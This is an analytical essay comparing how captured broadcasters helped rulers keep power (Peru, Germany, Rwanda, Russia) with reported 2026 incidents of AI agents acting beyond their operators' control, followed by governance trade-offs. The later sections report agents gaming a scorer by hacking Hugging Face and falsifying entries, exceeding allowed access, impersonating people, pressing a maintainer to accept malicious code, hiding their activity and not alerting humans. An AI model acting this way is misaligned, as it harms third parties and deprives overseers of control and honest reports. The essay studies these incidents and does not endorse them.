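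Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido think the owners' bargaining position had more effect on the size of their bribes. Suppose control of the news was worth $10 million a month to Montesinos, and one critical channel could destroy all of that value. Once he had bought four of the five channels, the fifth owner could demand almost $10 million a month. A congressman could not do the same, because Montesinos needed only ten votes and had 69 opposition members to choose from. He paid twelve to join Fujimori's party and five more to stay in their own parties as informants.

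McMillan and Zoido's other explanation is that television can create the common knowledge people need to protest together. Judges and opposition politicians also depend on the threat of protest, because a ruler can ignore a judgment that nobody hears about.

They write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and J is 1 if he controls the courts. They claim that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0, meaning that controlling the media is worth something by itself and controlling the courts as well is worth more, but controlling the courts without the media is worth nothing to him.

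The bribes are consistent with this ranking but don't prove it. The size of a bribe depends on the seller's bargaining position as well as the importance of what is sold, so a bribe a hundred times larger doesn't mean that television protected democracy a hundred times better. The bribes also show only what Montesinos believed was important. He also needed the courts to get control of one of his channels. In 1997, after Channel 2 had reported on torture in the intelligence service and on his unexplained income, the Interior Ministry stripped its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship. Only citizens could own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe.

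### The channel he left out

Montesinos did not buy Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owners were the family that owned *El Comercio*, and he may have thought they could not be bribed. The newspaper was founded in 1839 and was financially sound. He may also have thought the channel was too small to matter. He dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people.

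In September 2000, less than four months after Fujimori had won a third term in an election widely regarded as rigged, Montesinos's bookkeeper took a tape from his office. It showed Montesinos paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Two other congressmen obtained the tape and played it at a press conference. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then began to broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and some 1,600 people in the Montesinos network later faced criminal charges.

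One free channel may not be enough to bring down a captured state without other pressures. In Peru, economic growth had slowed to an average of 1.2% a year between 1998 and 2000, and the election had already brought protesters onto the streets. The evidence was also unusually good. Independent newspapers had reported corruption for years, and Montesinos had answered with denials and counter-accusations, but now Peruvians could watch him hand over the money.

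Ukraine had a similar scandal in the same year with a different result. A bodyguard secretly recorded President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. The tapes also included talk of getting rid of a journalist whose beheaded body was later found in a forest. Kuchma controlled television and the newspapers, so the transcripts spread on the internet. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. McMillan and Zoido accept that common knowledge of wrongdoing is not enough by itself, and that citizens must also expect enough others to act on it.

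### Broadcasts and votes in Germany, Russia and Italy

Peru is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened there with honest television. Economists have partly addressed this problem by studying places where hills or distance block a signal. If two otherwise similar villages lie on opposite sides of a ridge and only one receives a station, later differences between them may be due to the broadcasts. The method works only if reception is unrelated to other causes of the outcome, and if people who can receive a station listen to it.

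*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) applies this approach to the years before and after Hitler took power. While the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. This change of control was enough to reverse the effect, and in the March election radio access increased support for the Nazis.

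The Nazis became the largest party in parliament in July 1932, when others still controlled radio. Radio therefore cannot explain how they came within reach of power, though it may have helped them keep it. Its later effect depended on the audience. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had historically been low.

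*Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, measured the effect of independent news, rather than propaganda, on Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. It compared areas with and without access to NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. It estimated that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. This was a very large effect, since the government party won about 23% nationally. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, which ended the channel's independence but kept it on air.

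New voters and weak parties may partly explain the size of the effect. Many Russians in 1999 had little loyalty to a government party that was only months old, while most Americans in modern campaign experiments had stronger party loyalties. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a slanted channel could do in a country with settled parties.

Italy is closer to the case of a powerful private operator. Silvio Berlusconi owned much of the country's commercial television, which helped him win power but did not keep him in office. Danning cites research showing that areas with early access to Berlusconi's network gave his party more votes. Berlusconi became prime minister three times, but he also lost the elections of 1996 and 2006, and his opponent Romano Prodi formed the government after both.

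Access to outside information doesn't always weaken a regime either. Danning mentions a study of East Germany that found no association between access to West German television and protests against the communist government. This finding fits the Ukrainian case better than the Peruvian one.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Another use of the method concerns the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. RTLM, a private station founded by Hutu hardliners with close ties to the government, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that killers would not be punished.

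In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) calculated how much of each Rwandan village could receive RTLM, a radio station that broadcast calls for genocide, given the hills that blocked its signal. He measured participation by counting the people later prosecuted for violence in each village. In total, these were about 77,000 people in organised groups such as militias and 432,000 others. A one-standard-deviation increase in a village's RTLM coverage was associated with 12% to 13% more participation. Another station, which did not broadcast calls for genocide, had no such effect, so the result probably wasn't due to radio reception in general.

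He attributed about 51,000 of the 509,000 perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was larger among militia members, at more than a quarter. He estimated that the broadcasts drew in about 6,000 militia members in villages that could receive them and another 16,000 through contact with neighbouring villages. The broadcasts may have persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

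Danning doubts that reception is a good measure of listening. According to the reception data, RTLM reached less than 20% of the population, but 34% of households owned a radio in 1991. People may have carried radios to hillside fields or gathered where the signal was good. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours what he had heard. Danning also tested the model on villages left out of the calculation and found that adding radio reception did not improve its predictions of participation. Nyseth Brehm used the same data for larger districts and found no significant association between reception and the level of killing.

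These objections make the figure of 10% much less certain, but they do not all imply a smaller effect. If people in villages without a signal heard the messages from a man on a roof, those villages were exposed too, and comparing them with villages that had a signal would tend to underestimate RTLM's influence. A real but modest cause can also add very little to predictions when there are many other causes. Danning worked for FIRE, which opposes speech restrictions, and its summary, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, suits that position, but this does not affect whether his test was sound.

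Interviews with perpetrators also suggest that radio played a limited role. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), Straus rejected the idea that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. Danning reports that most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed said local people had mobilised them, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. In the 2019 version of the study, Straus still held that RTLM instigated some attacks, especially around the capital.

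If the radio station drew in 10% of perpetrators, it would have contributed to a vast crime, but it would not explain why the other 90% took part. Rwanda had been at war since 1990, and the extremists who had seized the government already had militias in the villages. The radio spread the state's violence against some of its citizens, but it probably did not cause the state to turn on them.

### Facebook in Myanmar

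In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that people spreading hatred had found Facebook useful in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. Facebook later acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence.

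Reports on Myanmar therefore show that hateful posts were common and that Facebook failed to deal with them, but not how much of the violence would have happened without the platform. Nobody has compared similar towns with and without Facebook, as researchers compared Rwandan villages, and soldiers on an organised operation may need orders more than persuasion. Danning mentions a 2017 study by Bergren and Bailard that found less violent conflict in parts of Myanmar with more access to mobile phones. But the study was about phones, not Facebook, and it appeared in the year the campaign began, so it provides little evidence about the attacks on the Rohingya.

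The causal evidence for Myanmar is much weaker than for Rwanda, where researchers still disagree despite having data from every prosecuted village. Myanmar does add a case in which the operator, a foreign company, had no wish to promote violence. Army officers and nationalist preachers used its service, which it barely supervised in the local language.

### Coups and the belief that they have won

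Broadcasting can also decide within hours who rules, before it has time to change anyone's political views. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters who control the main radio or television station can announce that they have already won. If officers think their colleagues believe the announcement, they stop resisting and the coup succeeds.

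A simple calculation, which is not Singh's, illustrates the logic. Suppose a colonel gains 1 if he backs the winning side and loses 10 if he backs the losing side. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, supporting it is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) to him, and opposing it is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. Supporting it is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A broadcast that raises his estimate of *p* from 40% to 60% would lead him to join the coup even if he still detests the plotters.

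In the Soviet Union in August 1991, coup plotters controlled state television but let the evening news show Boris Yeltsin defying them from atop a tank, and the coup collapsed within days. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers forced a presenter on the state channel to read their statement, but President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and told his supporters to go into the streets. The coup had failed by the next morning.

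Coups usually fail for several reasons at once, and plotters strong enough to hold a television station may well be strong enough to win anyway. Still, Singh's account explains why so many plotters head for the station first. It also suggests that an operator could influence a seizure of power without much lasting persuasion. The operator would have to give the right few thousand people a false impression of victory on one night, without any rival channel correcting it.

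### Whether the press falls first

Governments that dismantle democracy gradually are now a more common worry than coups. If they usually attack the press before the courts and elections, this would support the idea that controlling information helps a government dismantle other democratic institutions.

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates countries' democracies with the help of thousands of experts, described such an order in its *Democracy Report 2021*. Governments typically restrict the media and civil society first, then polarise the public and spread false information, and only later undermine elections. The next year's report, by Boese, Alizada and colleagues (2022), found freedom of expression declining substantially in 35 countries, up from five a decade earlier. This shows how common attacks on expression are, but it doesn't by itself establish that they come first.

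In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe a would-be autocrat who first captures judges, prosecutors and other neutral officials, and can then sideline people such as opposition politicians and newspaper owners.

Peru's institutions broke before the government controlled all of the country's television. Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, which helped him gain control over the judges, but Channel 2 was still investigating his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, in 1997. The order varies across the three countries where economists measured the effect of broadcasts on votes. Hitler gained control of the radio when he was appointed chancellor, and the Russian state took NTV after Vladimir Putin had won the presidency, while Berlusconi owned his channels before he entered politics.

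Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. A government can pressure editors for years in small ways that experts notice at once, whereas it may pack a court in a single vote. An attack on one institution can also make the next attack easier, as when the compliant judge handed over Ivcher's channel. Whichever institution they attacked first, most of these leaders already held office when they took control of the media. They could use police, budgets and appointments against media owners, powers that a company controlling only a feed or chatbot does not have.

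### Capture more often than collapse

Most of these cases fit capture better than general breakdown. Peru's institutions remained formally in place while Montesinos told their members what to do. The economy grew by an average of 4% a year from 1991 to 2000, and the government collected taxes and ended most of an insurgency.

Regimes like Fujimori's can last much longer than his did. McMillan and Zoido thought their findings might apply to Russia under Putin, Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad and Haiti under Jean-Bertrand Aristide, where governments held elections but the ruling party kept control. Putin is still the best-known example more than twenty years later. Mugabe ruled until the army removed him in 2017, and Malaysia's ruling coalition governed until voters defeated it in 2018. Aristide fell to a rebellion in 2004. Haiti's state has since come close to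 collapse, but poverty, an earthquake and armed gangs explain this far better than control of the news.

These four countries are not a random sample, and their rulers relied on police and patronage as well as friendly media. Researchers are also more likely to study captured information when it has serious consequences than when, for example, a government buys newspapers and still loses the next election. But the durable cases are not rare. An early draft of McMillan and Zoido's article cites a count of 21 countries in 2001 that had democratic institutions but whose governments broke the rules too often to count as democracies.

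Mass violence is a less common but much worse outcome. In Germany and Rwanda, captured radio helped governments that had already chosen to persecute a minority. Both regimes fell because they were defeated militarily, not because their propaganda had made the country ungovernable. Rwanda comes closest to general collapse, after a civil war, a presidential assassination and a coup. None of the cases supports the claim that control of information eventually destroys a state without such shocks. They give much better support to the narrower claim that it can help rulers keep power and, under some conditions, commit atrocities.

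Capture was not always permanent. Peru's courts tried Montesinos, and Malaysians voted out a government that had held power since independence. Because some captured countries recovered, the historical record is poor evidence that capture makes rule irreversible, although recovery often took decades and sometimes required a war.

### Where AI could break the pattern

Montesinos needed hundreds of accomplices to control a handful of channels. Any judge, editor or bookkeeper who helped him could betray him, and eventually one did. An operator that slants a chatbot needs far fewer people and doesn't need television owners to agree each day to the content of the evening news. If capture becomes possible with ten accomplices instead of 1,600, past regimes will be a poor guide to how soon one of them will expose it.

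The Kouri tape would also be less convincing today. Peruvians could dismiss an accusation in a newspaper but not a film of the bribe. Kouri had to claim that the $15,000 was a personal loan, which few people believed. A politician in his position could now call the film a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

But Montesinos had to deal with only a few widely watched channels, in a period when 95% of households in Lima had a television. People today combine television with several feeds, news sites and messages from friends, so someone who wanted to suppress a film would have many more outlets like Channel N to deal with. Activists would not need to put screens in the street, because most passers-by could watch it on their phones. Peru might therefore be too pessimistic a precedent for countries where people still use many independent sources.

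Personalisation could weaken both rulers and their opponents. Rwandan militias, Turkish soldiers and Peruvian protesters could infer from a national broadcast what everyone else was probably hearing. People can't infer this from a chatbot's private answers, which makes it harder for citizens to organise and for plotters to convince a whole army that their coup has already succeeded.

The price of capture could also rise or fall. A ruler who wanted to influence one dominant chatbot would deal with one company instead of five television owners, which is simpler. But its owners would have all the bargaining power that Channel 4 had, and they would be much too rich to bribe with cash. A government would probably have to offer contracts or threaten regulation, and it could fail if the company earned most of its money abroad.

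## What AI systems have done outside their operators' control

The record of AI systems acting outside their operators' control is much shorter than the history of captured newspapers and broadcasters. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, lists publicly reported cases in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. By 30 October 2026 the list had 59 entries, none from before July 2025, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

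The value of each case as evidence depends on where it happened. In a staged test, researchers create a situation, such as an impossible task, to see whether a model will misbehave. This can show that a behaviour is possible, but the researchers may have provoked it. In an evaluation, researchers measure what a model can do, so misbehaviour is more likely to be spontaneous, but they often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have. Ordinary use, in which a customer or employee gives an agent real work, is the best guide to what the public will experience, but outsiders rarely see complete records of it.

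### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts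 AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had already found answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they attacked a company partly to get round that check.

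METR had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. OpenAI's report emphasizes stealing answers more, but both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test.

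The agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but more than 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for several hours before the attack joined in. Between three and six agents in METR's whole set considered telling a human about the cheating and hacking, and none tried to.

### How OpenAI found out

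OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and made some repairs. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

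Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, then asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents that had broken into its own research systems. The next day, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

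OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

### Other tests that reached real systems

The news led Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that helped run the tests.

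The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. This might mean that more advanced models behave better, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

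The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. Its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI detected unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found that no real-world harm had resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

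Some of these agents wrongly believed that they could not solve the task within the rules, but others broke them even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

In October 2026, a staged test also spread to a live website. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents to obtain the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation whose benchmark the problems supposedly came from, and that some posed as Epoch AI staff.

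Epoch AI gave the agents a way to write to its employees and recorded 487 messages in three hours, along with more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

### Ordinary use

Known incidents from ordinary use look more like carelessness. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that sent a company's passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. An engineer had asked it to review software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing the passwords. The assistant eventually acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the passwords.

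Other cases are harder to classify. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. The hack became public in September. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed three more incidents on 9 October. Its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions and taken data from a state website without paying. These actions reached real authorities, and a false murder tip could harm an innocent person even without any hacking.

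Cross also cites a survey by the company Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals said they had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. The figure combines suspected and confirmed cases, so it is a poor measure of how common such actions are.

Evaluations probably exaggerate the risk to customers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into systems outside its task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Rare failures can still add up. If one run in 23,500 went wrong, as in Anthropic's review, and safeguards made this a hundred times less likely, an operator with ten million runs a day would have about four incidents a day. This example only illustrates scale, because the number of runs is invented and the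 two rates come from different companies' tests.

### Whether the agents wanted more than to finish a task

None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because the operators regained control without extraordinary effort or expense. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on 27 June but didn't think it had to.

On a narrow reading, the agents were trying too hard to complete a task. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI and OpenAI also attribute the incidents to persistence on hard or impossible tasks.

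On a more worrying reading, the agents' methods matter more than the tasks that prompted them. They collected credentials, recruited help and deceived people, which would be useful for many other goals. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting into parts of their environment they were not supposed to use, and that they did so more often as training went on. OpenAI considered the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure.

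There is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals. Nearly everything METR describes served the same test, and each agent's work ended with its run. But a group of agents could continue a project after the ones that started it had finished, even if none of them had a lasting goal. Agents near the end of their runs passed on their notes, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help others. OpenAI thinks this behavior grew out of training in which cooperation between agents was useful.

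The evidence for power-seeking is stronger if power means access to computers and credentials. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring these, as instrumental convergence predicts. However, the agents seem to have wanted the access mainly for the test. Activity fell sharply after the search of Hugging Face revealed little about the scorer, although many runs also ended at about that time. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but METR found that such scruples rarely limited what agents did.

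The clearest example of resistance to correction comes from AISI. When someone publicly challenged an agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Some agents in the Trajectory Labs test also returned to a site after researchers tried to steer them away. But they had been told never to give up, so they may have been obeying a reckless instruction.

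About 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that METR examined contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small trials meant to fool the scorer. METR saw very few attempts to mislead people. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, some waited for access to return, and one told the others that their access had ended.

No agent in these accounts defied a shutdown order. This does not show that they would all have obeyed one, because OpenAI and AISI ended the runs from outside, without needing the agents' cooperation. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper inquiry into such incidents should examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not include that question.

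### Compared with the evidence on control of information

| | Control of information | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Experiments show that feeds and chatbots can shift opinions, and Grok shows that slanted answers reach the public | Agents broke into real companies and tried to deceive real people |
| Harm so far | Governments used captured broadcasters to keep power and, in some countries, to promote mass violence; nobody has shown comparable harm from AI | Intrusions, stolen data and leaked passwords, with no deaths in the cases above |
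| Extrapolation | From shifts in opinion to the failure of institutions | From a few days of unsanctioned hacking to systems that nobody can stop |
| Who reports it | Mostly academics, users and outside testers | Mostly developers, along with AISI, security companies and some of the victims |

The incidents are direct evidence that agents will act without permission, whereas the experiments on opinion only suggest what a political operator might achieve. Investigators can read much of an agent's reasoning, while outsiders do not know exactly why someone edited Grok's instructions. But an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the agent. METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model's account was misleading.

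Control of information has done far more harm than AI agents have, if radio and television are included. The comparison is uneven, because rulers have had a century to misuse broadcasting, while companies have only recently given agents much freedom. If only AI is included, the record is short for both dangers. Researchers have measured shifts in opinion but have not identified any institution that failed because of them. The agents' victims were able to repair most of the damage or had not noticed it.

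Peru shows that a government can use captured media to hold on to power, so the open question is whether AI makes this easier or harder to reverse. No comparable case shows how a break-in by AI agents could lead to permanent loss of control. To cause that, the systems would need greater abilities and probably longer-lasting aims, and they would have to keep people from shutting them down. Their abilities may be improving quickly, since OpenAI's agents went from leaving each other notes in May to breaking into another company in July.

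Much of the evidence on loss of control comes from companies that sell AI, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That seems unlikely for the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face announced before OpenAI knew it was responsible. AISI also had little motive for a stunt, since it has no model to sell and a report that its tests had targeted members of the public reflected badly on it.

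A more serious concern is that developers decide what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR spent six days at the company and took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them apart from the redactions it notes. It also admits that, when editing the report, it considered whether its choices might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. In Manifold's list, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident and fully explained the cause in only 24% of cases.

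The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). ITPro mentions claims that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but neither company has published a count that large.

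Operators of feeds and chatbots also keep secrets, but outsiders can collect the posts and answers and check them for slant. Outsiders have no such access to what an agent does inside a company's test environment. If that agent broke into a business and the business never noticed, the public would learn of it only if the developer checked its records and chose to publish what it found.

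## Whether measures against one danger increase the other

If the public learns about a rogue agent only when its developer reports it, one remedy is to let fewer companies build AI agents and to watch those companies closely. But this would give those companies more power over everyone else. People who are more worried about that power want to spread AI more widely, even though some people would be careless with it. The table shows how common proposals could lower one danger and raise the other.

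| Measure | Danger it lowers, and how | How it may raise the other |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing developers | Loss of control: a regulator can keep careless developers out | Large companies can afford a licence more easily, and officials can favour their friends |
| Restricting access | Loss of control: fewer people can give a dangerous model reckless tasks | Approved users gain abilities that their rivals and critics lack |
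| Coordinated pauses | Loss of control: researchers have longer to find and fix faults | The leading companies get used to making decisions together |
| A single national project | Loss of control: no domestic competitor pushes it to hurry | One group runs the best systems, and nobody else can check them |
| Competition | Power concentration: users can leave an operator they distrust | Companies cut safety work to release products first |
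| Open models | Power concentration: anyone can inspect, run and retrain them | Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards |
| Limits on mergers | Power concentration: a company cannot buy up its rivals | More companies stay in the race |

### Whether a monopoly would be safer

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control is about 10% (1 − 0.98^5). With a single developer working to the same standards, the chance would be 2%, or perhaps less because it would have no rival to beat. Someone who fears loss of control might therefore favour a single national project.

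80,000 Hours makes a similar argument, although it ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It says that a sole developer would be under less pressure to skimp on safety, and that there could be no war between great powers if one country held all the power. Fewer people could also use AI to make biological weapons if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

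It replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical methods could reduce these risks without a monopoly, and that some measures against power concentration also make AI takeover less likely. It adds that the struggle to become the monopolist could be more dangerous than the monopoly itself, because companies or countries that expected the winner to take everything would take greater risks to avoid losing. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether power concentration would increase or reduce the other risks overall.

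The last reply is the most convincing, because no government can create a worldwide monopoly by decree. A national project could end the race between American companies but intensify the race with China, roughly as happens in the Apex AI story.

### Restricted access to models that can hack

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading concentrates power and makes society more fragile. Enforcing such a policy would require restricting open models, which would leave fewer developers. Many products would then rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. A society that counted on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model or another country built its own. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences of everyone who might be attacked.

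People who fear loss of control can reply that a society can learn from an attack only if it survives. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Stronger defences also take time to build, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

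Restricting access therefore makes most sense as a way to give defenders a head start, because a model that finds security holes is useful both to the engineers who repair them and to the criminals who exploit them. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos Preview, which members of a consortium called Project Glasswing use to find security holes in critical infrastructure.

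Critics of Glasswing say the same arrangement gives its members a commercial advantage. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April ProMarket analysis that argued that exclusive access could violate the American ban on agreements in restraint of trade, and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks. It also warns that a company that helps set safety thresholds can influence when a competitor's model passes them.

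Limiting access to hacking tools does not by itself give anyone control over what people read. The greater worry is that whoever has a large lead in hacking could break into other people's systems. 80,000 Hours describes a coup in which the plotters hack a country's military AI, and it suggests sharing capabilities that are too dangerous for the public with several trusted parties, such as Congress and outside auditors. Criminals would still have no access, but people other than the developer and its chosen customers would know what the model could do.

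### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Amodei's September proposal has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, behave in ways that researchers can usefully study.

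The second step is legally awkward because, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, an agreement between rivals to develop AI more slowly can look like any other agreement to restrict output. Amodei asked for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt companies need one, since the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. American regulators said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems, but their statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. Anthropic could probably warn OpenAI about a security flaw, but a joint promise to delay their next models would be much riskier legally.

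Opponents see the proposal as a bid for market power. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules. China's *Global Times* described the plan as a way to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race.

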